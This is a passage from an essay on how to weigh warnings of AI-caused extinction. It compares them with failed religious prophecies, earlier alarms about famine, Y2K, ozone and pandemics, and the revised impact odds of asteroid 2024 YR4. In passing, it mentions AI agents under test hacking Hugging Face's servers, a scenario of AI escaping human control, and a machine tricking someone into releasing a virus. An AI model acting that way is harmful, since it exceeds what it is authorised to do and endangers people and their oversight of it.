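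William Miller, an American farmer and preacher, predicted the date of Christ's return using a calculation that anyone could check. He took a verse in the Book of Daniel that mentions 2,300 days, read each day as a year and counted forward from 457 BC to about 1843. When the period he had named ran out in the spring of 1844, his followers revised the date to 22 October. The arithmetic was sound and the revision was prompt, but nothing connected the number in Daniel with events in the nineteenth century. Being able to check a calculation is therefore useful only if one can also check the reasons for thinking that its inputs bear on the future.

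Recht also thinks that charts and simulations have given modern millenarians an "illusory objectivity", a habit he traces to computer models of overpopulation in the 1970s. An exponential curve looks equally authoritative whether or not the process behind it will continue. He is right that a forecast is no more credible for coming from a program. But a modeler has to write the assumptions into the program, so a critic can change one and see how the forecast changes, which isn't possible with a religious vision.

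Recht's other complaint weakens the comparison with prophecy. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might escape human control, "design documents, not forecasts". He means that their authors compile what engineers and executives say they want to build, and that companies then spend trillions of dollars trying to build it. If so, the authors deserve less credit for foresight when a prediction comes true. But unlike prophecies of the Second Coming, the predictions become more likely because companies are spending money to fulfil them.

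Stating a probability is more honest when the forecaster is unsure, but it makes the forecast harder to refute. Prophets who claim certainty about a day are wrong if it passes quietly, whereas ten quiet years would barely count against Hubinger's 10%. When a forecaster changes a date, the reason matters. Miller's followers moved theirs because it had passed, while some AI forecasters have moved their dates before those dates arrived, both earlier and later, in response to what new systems could do.

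### From resemblance to falsehood

Thelot concludes from the likeness that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The only support given for taking the warnings less seriously is an account of where they came from.

Philosophers call this mistake the *genetic fallacy*, which means treating the origin of a claim as proof that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dozed off by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreaming is a bad way to find the structure of a molecule, but benzene is a ring, and other chemists could confirm this by experiment regardless of how Kekulé thought of it.

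Origins are not always irrelevant, however. A *debunking argument* uses them more carefully:

1. People hold a belief because of a certain cause.
2. The cause would have made them hold it whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.

The argument depends on its second step. If the cause operates regardless of the truth, people are as likely to believe the claim when it is false as when it is true, so their belief has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Suppose the smoke alarm from the earlier example has a stuck switch and sounds every evening. The sound is then no evidence of a fire, so the chance of one remains 1 in 10,000. It doesn't drop to zero, because a broken alarm does not prevent fires. Similarly, a completely successful debunking of AI forecasts would remove the forecasters' belief as evidence. The listener would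 return to the probability that the other evidence supported, and would still have no reason to think extinction impossible.

Most debunking is only partial. Suppose a religious inheritance makes a certain group 60% likely to become alarmed about AI if there is no danger, and the group is 90% likely to become alarmed if there is. Their alarm would still be weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 0.57%.

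The second step is also doubtful in the case of AI. Nearly everyone in the English-language dispute grew up in a culture shaped by Christianity, including the people who find the idea absurd. An inheritance that both sides share cannot by itself explain why they disagree. It may affect some temperaments more than others, but a defender of the debunking argument would need evidence for this, such as a finding that researchers from countries with little Christian or Jewish influence worry less about extinction than equally knowledgeable AI researchers elsewhere. Paul Christiano's statement that recent progress had changed his mind is also evidence against the second step, though weak, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

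A statistical version of the comparison avoids the question of origins. It groups together all claims that a godlike being will soon arrive, that people who prepare will enjoy heaven on earth and that everyone will otherwise perish. Every such claim whose date has passed was false, so the next one deserves a credence close to zero. This is a proper base-rate argument, but its weakness is that the answer depends on the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison. A warning that a more capable power is coming also fits the class of societies that met strangers with far better weapons. Many societies did so over the past five centuries, and some lost their land, their independence and most of their people.

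Choosing between the classes requires asking why the earlier claims failed. The prophets were wrong because their sources, such as visions and numbers in scripture, had no connection with what was going to happen, not because they described something powerful or said it would come soon. If AI forecasts have the same defect, they belong in the same class and deserve the same credence. Readers can find out whether they have it only by examining the argument, not by comparing the stories.

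Climate science is a good test of this reasoning. Recht, who is more sympathetic to climate activists than to AI forecasters, sees the same pattern in both: an exponential curve, a disaster and a demand that everyone listen. If that pattern were enough to discredit a forecast, it would discredit climate forecasts too. People who accept climate forecasts but reject forecasts of AI extinction need another reason, and they have one. Climate models describe a physical process that scientists can measure, and decades of past projections can be compared with what happened. Forecasts of superintelligence predict a break with everything observed so far. This is a serious objection, and it doesn't depend on any resemblance to religious prophecy.

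### Löwith, Blumenberg and the idea of progress

Historians of ideas had a similar argument about progress in the mid-twentieth century. Moynihan retells it as a guide to the dispute over AI.

In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a secular version of Christian eschatology. Christians had taught that history was moving towards salvation. Modern thinkers dropped God, kept the movement towards a better end, and claimed to have reached the idea by reason alone. On Löwith's account this made the idea illegitimate, because modern thinkers prided themselves on taking nothing from religious dogma. Moynihan calls this tactic "genealogical undermining", which means attacking the rational standing of an idea by pointing to its origins.

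Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Löwith had the history wrong. In his account, the apocalypse kept failing to arrive throughout the Middle Ages, and people gradually stopped thinking of time as something God had arranged from outside. They began to see history as their own work, a slow accumulation of discoveries and inventions, and the idea of progress grew out of that experience. But Christianity had also taught people to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole is for. They used progress to answer it because it was the nearest idea available, even though it could not do so. Blumenberg called this *reoccupation*, meaning that a new idea takes over the position an old one has vacated.

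His reply lets a judge separate the part of a belief that has its own support from the part that only fills the vacant position. For example, medical records support the claim that medicine cures more diseases than it did in 1800. The claim that history is moving towards a perfect society does not follow from any number of cures, and only fills the vacant position.

The same division applies to AI. "A system more capable than people could escape their control and kill them" is a claim that people can debate using evidence about machines. "A superintelligence that shares our values will settle every question and bring history to its proper end" goes much further, and it meets a need that religion created. Moynihan finds this expectation among some of the people most worried about AI, who hope it will come true if the danger passes. He thinks it distorts their judgement by making everything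 seem to depend on one imminent decision. He admits that he may have overreached in the same way in the conclusion of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of extinction. But he insists that none of this shows that AI is safe.

One of his examples is about a different ending, in which the Earth freezes. During the First World War, the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin watched the moon rise over the trenches and foresaw a day when the Earth would be as white and dead as the moon. He was thinking of the physics of heat, according to which suns burn out and planets freeze. He also believed that intelligence would escape this fate by leaving humanity behind. The first belief is roughly what astronomers still expect, while the second came from his theology. A listener who rejected both because a priest held them would have been wrong to reject the first.

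If Christian ancestry discredits a belief, then by Löwith's argument it also discredits the confidence that technology will turn out well, which was his actual target. Critics of AI forecasts seldom mention this. Someone who dismisses a warning about AI as old religion but trusts progress to solve the problem is relying on another belief descended from Christian eschatology.

### What believers do when the date passes

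The comparison with prophecy implies that believers will hold on to a forecast after events have refuted it, and will preach it harder. The source usually cited for this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

The psychologists studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences and waited with it. When no saucer came, Martin produced a new message early on the 21st, which said the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The psychologists reported that the followers, who had avoided publicity until then, now telephoned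 newspapers, and they attributed this change to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it very uncomfortable to admit that it was false, and winning new believers makes the prophecy seem truer.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of them recently unsealed, and concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine that September, and Riecken himself wrote of "a great deal of proselytizing" in his notes for 18 December. After the date passed, the group broke up. Martin told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine in 1955 that she had not really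 expected anyone to pick her up physically. Kelly found no trace of the prophecy or the new message in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

The psychologists also helped to cause what they reported. Martin's followers had come to regard Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. That night, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to stop believing, and his speech became prime evidence for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing, which produced the message about the cancelled flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group's members.

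Kelly's case is strong on recruitment and on the psychologists' conduct, but less decisive on belief, because he counts only belief in the particular flood and message. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space, and the historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment had deepened. Kelly also takes Martin's remark to the magazine that she never expected a physical rescue as a retraction. But she had sent her followers into the garden to wait for one, so she may have been adjusting the prophecy to protect it.

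Other cases do not support Festinger's prediction either. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which recruitment stayed flat or fell after a prophecy failed. Lorne Dawson (1999) reviewed studies of at least twelve groups and concluded that many survive a failed prophecy, for more complicated reasons than Festinger gave. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) answers that scholars miss the groups that vanish, and that even among the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Groups that drew their prophecy from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on one person's revelations.

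If that last finding extends beyond religion, a community that bases its AI forecasts on science could probably survive several missed dates, because science is a widely accepted authority. Its survival would not be evidence that the forecasts were right. Critics also cannot cite Festinger to show that its members are bound to cling to a refuted belief. In a forum discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a reader pointed out that the psychologists may be the best example of their own theory, since they made a bold prediction, saw it fail and went on to promote it with great success.

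A judge of forecasts needs to know how far to lower confidence in a forecast when its date passes, and can sometimes calculate this. Marcus Williams gave a 70% chance of catastrophe within three years. If no regulation or slowdown comes and people are still alive in late 2029, his forecast will have given that outcome a probability of 30%, while a rival forecast of a 1% chance of catastrophe will have given it 99%. The evidence would then favour the rival by 3.3 to 1, and a listener who had been evenly divided between the two should give Williams's view about 23%. The listener could reasonably keep some concern, but would need a new argument to restore the rest.

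This kind of accounting doesn't work for prophecies when nobody has settled in advance what they mean. In Herodotus, the oracle tells King Croesus that if he attacks Persia he will destroy a great empire. He attacks and destroys his own. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article on prophecy in Herodotus, argues that events refute only the specific expectations people draw from a prophecy, never the prophecy itself. Likewise, the claim that "AI will one day be extremely dangerous" can survive any number of missed dates, so only versions with a date can earn or lose credit.

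### Which features count against a forecast

Some features of prophecy are reasons to doubt any forecast that has them, because they allow the forecast to stand regardless of the facts. The clearest example is a source that nobody else can check. Martin's followers could not question the extraterrestrials, and a listener cannot check the claim of an AI researcher who says only that insiders know how bad things are. The listener can judge such a forecast only by the speaker's sincerity and record.

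Predictions about an agent with unlimited power raise a subtler problem. If God can do anything, no obstacle can count against a prediction of what God will do. Some arguments about superintelligence have the same form, because they assume the machine would find a way round any defence a critic proposes. But a machine, unlike God as Ockham conceived him, needs electricity, materials, time and often people's cooperation. Biologists can dispute an argument that names the route, such as Thomas Larsen's example of a machine that tricks someone into releasing a virus, but they have nothing to dispute if the argument is only that the machine would be clever enough to manage somehow. Leaving out the route weakens the argument, though its conclusion may still be true for another reason.

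A forecast also deserves less confidence if it promises a just ending or claims that history must reach that ending. Physical processes do not sort people by merit, and nothing guarantees that they end at a satisfying point. This is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts of paradise than forecasts of extinction, since extinction would kill everyone, including the people who warned of it. If a predicted date passes and the forecaster remains just as confident, the forecast was probably never based on evidence.

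The other resemblances are mostly matters of style. Urgency, enormous stakes, talk of gods, large meetings and members who give away part of their income all make a movement look religious, but they don't affect whether its claims are true. A forecast with a near deadline is less probable than the same forecast with a distant one, but this applies to forecasts about anything. Cranks are usually few in number, but so are the first people to notice a real problem.

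The resemblance does justify giving less weight to how widely a forecast of catastrophe has spread. Stories about the end of the world appeal to people who grew up with such stories, and Moynihan calls existential risk "treacherously well-shaped" to fill the space that older religions left. A claim that resembles those stories will spread further than a duller one with equally good evidence. The 150 million views of Jacob Coxon's post are therefore very weak evidence that he is right, and so is the number of people who repeat the warning without having studied it. The resemblance does not justify giving less weight to a forecaster's written reasons, because readers can check those whatever made them popular.

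## Comparing the warning with earlier warnings

A critic can also argue, without mentioning religion, that many people have forecast the end of civilisation and civilisation is still here, so the next such forecast deserves little belief. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. His list starts after the First World War, when many writers and politicians feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation. It continues through radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming to AI. He thinks the public loses interest in each predicted apocalypse when it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years.

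In one of Landau-Taylor's cases, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through attacks from the air. European civilisation survived the Second World War, which by Landau-Taylor's estimate killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War. Even this case is hard to score, though, because Baldwin was right about the bombing of cities.

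Landau-Taylor doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and he accepts that each forecast needs its own evaluation. Other people use the argument more crudely. algon33 recalls in *the doomers were right* that the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander replied to such comparisons on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that people worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol, which both did great harm, so a critic would have to show that needless panic is more common than neglect. He added that the fear of coffee was partly correct. Monarchs thought that coffee houses would breed revolution, and plotters did meet in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

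Alexander's main objection is to the way people pick examples. Someone who sets out to find Russia's advantages in a war will find some whichever side is winning, so one more example is almost no evidence of who is winning. He admits that his own side does this too. Its members like to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one.

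Alexander's own list of prophecies of mass death that came true has a similar fault. It includes the Black Death and AIDS, but a disaster belongs on the list only if somebody forecast it. Measuring how often warnings come true requires a list of warnings, including the forgotten ones, and the outcome of each.

### Which cases to count

The answer depends heavily on the reference class, as this table shows.

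| Reference class | Record | Starting probability | What the probability refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday prophecies | Say 100 failures and no successes | About 1% | The next such prophecy coming true |
| Scientists' warnings of large-scale harm | Mixed | Perhaps between a quarter and three quarters | The harm being real, though rarely extinction |
| Mammal species in general | A typical species lasts about a million years | About 0.01% per century | Extinction, whether or not anyone warned of it |
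| Large mammals in North America around the time people arrived | More than two thirds of the genera died out | Over 65% | Extinction when a more capable species arrives |

The 1% comes from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures in a row and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is

P = 1 / (n + 2)

After a hundred failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/102 probability of coming true. A critic would need about 261 failures to reach the superforecasters' 0.38%. The rule starts by assuming that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. This favors the prediction, so a reader who began with more doubt would arrive at a lower probability. Anyone can also lower the result by counting more failed cults, although the collapse of a cult in 1850 has no effect on what machines can do.

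The range for scientists' warnings is a rough impression from the cases below, which are not a random sample because they are all well known. The two rows about mammals don't involve warnings. The first covers the ordinary hazards of climate, disease and competition over millions of years. The second suits someone who thinks a superintelligence would be to people what people were to the giant ground sloth, although biologists still dispute how many of the species in that row died out because of hunters and how many because of a changing climate.

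As with the prophecies, choosing the right row depends on why earlier warnings failed or came true, not on a statistical rule. Finding out why requires a closer look at individual cases.

### Famine, computers, ozone and pandemics

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the first edition, which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) has "the 1970s and 1980s" instead, because a later edition added a decade to the prediction. In 1971 Ehrlich also said that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000.

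Ehrlich had some evidence. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, and older scientists had published similar warnings since the 1940s. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, a sympathetic obituary, describes his predictions as overstated but at least plausible at the time. But his forecast depended on how much more food farmers could grow, and he had no good measurement of that.

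The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022, counting only famines that killed more than 100,000. Even if all of them had died in the 1970s, the toll would have been less than a twentieth of 200 million, the smallest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean. Famine had killed about 130 million people over the previous hundred years. *Reason* adds that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024.

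Ehrlich's forecast of the number of deaths was wrong by a wide margin, but critics who say that hunger simply went away are also wrong. The World Peace Foundation counts about five new famines per decade before 1950 and about four afterwards, and deaths over the last five years match the total for 1990 to 2000.

Ehrlich's critics usually also cite the bet he lost to the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich wagered that the real price of five metals would rise between 1980 and 1990. It fell by more than half, and he posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Economists who later reran the bet for other ten-year periods found that he would have won in most of them, so the lost bet is much weaker evidence against him than the famine figures.

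The year 2000 computer fault arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many machines would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banks, power grids and hospitals, and the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a resulting world recession at 70%. Anyone could test part of the warning by setting a computer's clock forward. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In one of the failures that did occur, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

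Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less on repairs and also had little trouble. This suggests that much of the spending in other countries was unnecessary, or that technicians could have fixed most faults as they appeared. The comparison is imperfect because those three countries relied less on computers than the United States did and used software that engineers elsewhere had already corrected. The fault was probably real, but its predicted consequences were probably exaggerated.

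The warning about ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, turned out to be too mild. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Other chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory. Estimates of the eventual loss rose and fell as laboratory measurements improved, and by 1984 a report from the US National Research Council had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. The next year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had missed this loss because they left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds.

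Governments agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Landau-Taylor includes replacing the chemicals among the problems that industry was perfectly able to solve. Industry was able to solve it, but manufacturers made the change because governments required it in response to the warning, not simply because a better product had come along.

Pandemic warnings had a poor reputation before 2020. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. In 2005 a senior United Nations official said that bird flu could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, but no such pandemic followed. In September 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million. Covid-19 appeared within months. The World Health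 Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of the world's population.

Dismissing the 2019 warning because of the earlier false alarms would have been a serious mistake. The board had a real base rate of four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009. But it gave no date, so it deserves less credit for foresight than the timing suggests.

In these four cases, the warnings did best where other people could check the mechanism or count earlier events of the same kind. Ehrlich's warning, which relied on a limit nobody had measured, did worst. Like Ehrlich's, forecasts of extinction by AI rely on something nobody can yet measure, in this case what a superintelligence would do. Unlike Ehrlich, most of these forecasters think people could still prevent the disaster.

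### An asteroid whose odds rose and then collapsed

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three centres that monitor impact risks soon all published a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives its width as 40 to 90 metres, enough to devastate a local region but not to threaten humanity. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once every few thousand years, according to ESA's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon*.

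The chance of an impact passed 1% at the end of January. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the later figures as 2.3% in early February, 3.1% on the 18th, 1.5% on the 19th, 0.28% after another night of observations, and finally 0.004%. The 3.1% was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's figure peaked at 2.8%.

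Someone who followed the news might conclude that the astronomers had raised a false alarm and then corrected it, but each figure was right for the observations available at the time. Astronomers knew the asteroid's path well and were much less sure how far along it the asteroid would be on the day. Its possible positions therefore formed a long, thin line, and the Earth lay across part of it. If every position on the line is equally likely,

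P ≈ width of the Earth / length of the line

The Earth is 12,756 km wide, so if the line of possible positions is about 1.28 million km long, the probability of impact is 1%. New observations shorten the line, and as long as the Earth is still on it, the Earth takes up a larger share. When the line is about 410,000 km long, the probability is 3.1%. ESA explained, while the probability was still rising, that it keeps rising until the Earth is no longer on the line, and then drops. The real calculation doesn't treat all positions as equally likely, but the principle is the same. In late February, observations from the largest ground-based telescopes shortened the line enough to exclude the Earth.

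Before the probability collapsed, Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency told CBS News that he expected it to drop to zero. If the astronomers expected that, why didn't they publish a figure close to zero straight away?

Imagine 1,000 asteroids, each with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, ten of which will hit. A round of observations clears 667 of them. The other 333 include all ten that will hit, so each now has a 3% chance. A second round clears 323 more and shows that the remaining ten are on course. Most of the asteroids that reached 3% then fall to zero, as an astronomer would expect. If she had announced zero for all 333 in advance, she would have been wrong about ten of them. A good forecaster can think a probability is likely to fall, but the small chance of a very large rise has to balance the likely fall, so that the average of the possible future values equals the present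 one.

The same reasoning shows why extending the trend is a mistake. A reader commenting on ESA's (2025) log of updates calculated that the probability would exceed 50% by 2032 if it kept growing at the same monthly rate. But an astronomer who expected the probability to reach 50% would already have had to publish 50%.

Something similar happened with the Moon. New observations in May 2025 raised the estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon from 3.8% to 4.3%, according to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025). The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km. In 2004, the estimated chance that the much larger asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth reached almost 3%, then fell when astronomers found Apophis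 in images taken three months before its discovery.

An AI researcher whose estimate rises from 2% to 10% and later falls to almost nothing may likewise have been right each time, so the fall does not prove that the earlier alarm was foolish. But astronomers apply the same method to many asteroids, so they can check whether about 3% of those whose estimated chance of impact reaches 3% go on to hit. AI researchers have only one case and no agreed method, so an outsider can't tell a sound revision from a change of mood.

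### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. Suppose that scientists issue 100 warnings, 30 of them about real dangers, and that people avert 20 of those 30 disasters. A critic who counts the ten disasters that happen will say that the scientists were right 10% of the time, although they were right about the danger in 30% of cases. The 10% is the chance of disaster when people respond as they usually do, and the 30% is the chance if they ignore the warning. A government that cited the 10% to justify ignoring the next warning would be using the wrong figure.

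Ozone is the clearest example. In 2009 researchers led by NASA scientists simulated a world without limits on chlorofluorocarbons and found that about two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. That loss is a calculation, but scientists had already measured both the chlorine and the damage it was doing.

Anyone whose forecast fails can also excuse it by saying that the warning prevented the catastrophe. Ehrlich had written that no crash programme could stop the famines, so his forecast was false even if, as his defenders might argue, the new varieties of wheat and rice that raised harvests in Asia saved many lives. The measures he favoured also did harm. The Los Angeles Times column quotes the science writer Charles Mann on the population programmes of that period, in which governments sterilised millions of people, often by coercion.

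The excuse that heeding the warning prevented the catastrophe is much more convincing if the forecaster named a sufficient remedy beforehand and people then adopted it. It is also easier to test if some people did not adopt the remedy, as with the countries that did little about the year 2000 computer bug. With AI, there may be no such comparison. If governments slow its development and no catastrophe follows, the people who warned will say that the slowdown worked, critics will say that it was never necessary, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without it.

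### Forecasts that nobody could record as true

The other, more basic distortion is that if a forecast of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it. Critics will therefore find no correct extinction forecasts, whether humanity has been safe all along or very lucky.

Suppose one historian thinks the total risk of extinction since 1945 was 1% and another thinks it was 50%. Humanity's survival had a probability of 99% on the first view and 50% on the second, so it seems to favour the first by about 2 to 1. Some philosophers reject this inference because no historian could have observed extinction, while others think survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way. This disagreement makes little difference when judging forecasts, because a ratio of 2 to 1 would only reduce a 5% credence in the higher estimate to about 2.6%.

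This defence helps people who warn about AI less than they might like. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions of others would have survived to see that he was right. Most of the disasters on Landau-Taylor's list would also have left survivors, so those failed forecasts still count as evidence, at least about forecasts of collapse.

Disasters that leave survivors can also help to estimate the chance of larger ones. Astronomers can count small asteroids and old craters to work out how much rarer larger impacts are. Estimates for diseases and famines are much rougher, because a few events cause most of the deaths. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed about 30 million people, which by the World Peace Foundation's figures is more than three times the toll of all the great famines in the more than 50 years that followed. Someone who had studied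 only the years after 1970 would badly underestimate how deadly a famine can be. The threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, under 3% of those alive, but the Black Death probably passed the threshold.

Smaller accidents with AI can provide similar evidence if the same cause could produce a larger one. When AI agents under test hacked Hugging Face's servers, it became more credible that such systems will do things nobody authorised, but the incident didn't show that they would or could kill anyone. A long period without serious accidents would be reassuring, but less so to people who share Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, summarised by Landau-Taylor, that researchers must succeed completely on their first attempt to give a superintelligence human goals. If that view is right, there might be no chance to recover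 from the first serious failure.

### How far an alarming feature should lower a credence

Even a perfect record of past warnings would usually justify only a limited change of mind. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

A listener starts with a credence of 5% that a certain warning is true. The warning has an alarming feature, such as a vivid description of mass death within twenty years. Suppose that this feature appears in 90% of false warnings and 60% of true ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, 50 are true and 950 are false. The feature appears in 30 of the true warnings and 855 of the false ones, so 30 of the 885 warnings that have it are true, or about 3.4%. In the form used earlier,

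odds after = 1/19 × 0.60/0.90 = 1/28.5

The listener's credence falls only from 5% to 3.4%, although nine out of ten false warnings have the feature, because most true warnings have it too. People who discover a real danger also tend to sound alarmed. For credence to fall further, the feature has to be rare among true warnings.

| Share of false warnings with the feature | Share of true warnings with it | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 5% |
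|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 0.07 | 0.38% |

The last row shows how rare a single feature would have to be among true warnings to lower someone's estimate from 5% to the superforecasters' figure. An alarming tone is very unlikely to be that rare. A mechanism that experiments have contradicted might be, but anyone who has found one has already examined the argument and has little need for the statistics of past warnings.

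A critic might instead combine several weak features. Seven of them, each with a likelihood ratio of two thirds, would lower the credence to about 0.3% if they were independent. But vivid language, a near deadline, heavy press coverage and demands for emergency action tend to occur together, so once a listener has counted one, the others add much less evidence.

If the feature appears in 60% of true warnings and 90% of false ones, as in the same invented example, it is missing from 40% of the true and 10% of the false. A calm warning, which lacks the feature, should then raise the listener's credence from 5% to about 17%. Anyone who finds that increase absurd should also not use these numbers to lower their credence when the feature is present.

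## Testing for motivated reasoning on both sides

Earlier false alarms lower confidence in a new warning only a little, so critics often ask what the people giving the warning stand to gain. Defenders of the warning ask the same about anyone who offers reassurance. Both questions are fair, but alleging a motive is much easier than showing that it changed what someone believes.

### The motives people allege

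In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen made several of the usual allegations against people alarmed about AI. He suggested that some inventors who express dread about their work are claiming credit for its importance. He also wrote that professional AI safety researchers are paid to be pessimists, and that others are sincere crusaders with a mission to save the world. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so his own financial motives can be questioned too. Some people who share the alarm admit to two other motives, loyalty to their group and the wish to be proved right after taking a public position.

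The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (7 October 2026), blames the industry as a whole. He argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate for years by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines. In his view, they encourage a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and the fear of extinction flatters them by implying that their cleverness makes AI dangerous. Ball thinks they now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he accuses them of motivated reasoning at least as much as of lying.

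Ball also mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stephen Hawking's repeated warnings. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford and Hawking a physicist at Cambridge, and neither had an AI company to promote. The industry therefore probably didn't invent the story, although it may well have helped spread it.

Critics also allege that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects several versions of this allegation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said such talk encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote that it lets companies look responsible and lets politicians hide their failure to deal with present problems.

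Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument in three steps:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from that harm.

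For each effect in the first step, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but so do executives in many other industries, and those in tobacco and energy used it to play down dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction may occur.

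Their examples can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so a critic could accuse him of having a motive too. But nobody has to trust Uuk to check which bills Newsom signed. Even if talk of extinction does distract people, a company can benefit from a belief without having adopted it for that reason.

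The tobacco comparison suggests profit as the most obvious motive for reassurance. Career concerns are another. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements discouraged employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. If that is true, the silence of some employees was weak evidence that they felt safe. People who worry about AI also say that the unworried are in denial, because it is easier to decide that the danger is imaginary than to think about one's own death. Some of the worried admit that they too are strongly tempted to believe AI is safe, because they hope it will cure diseases and save people they love.

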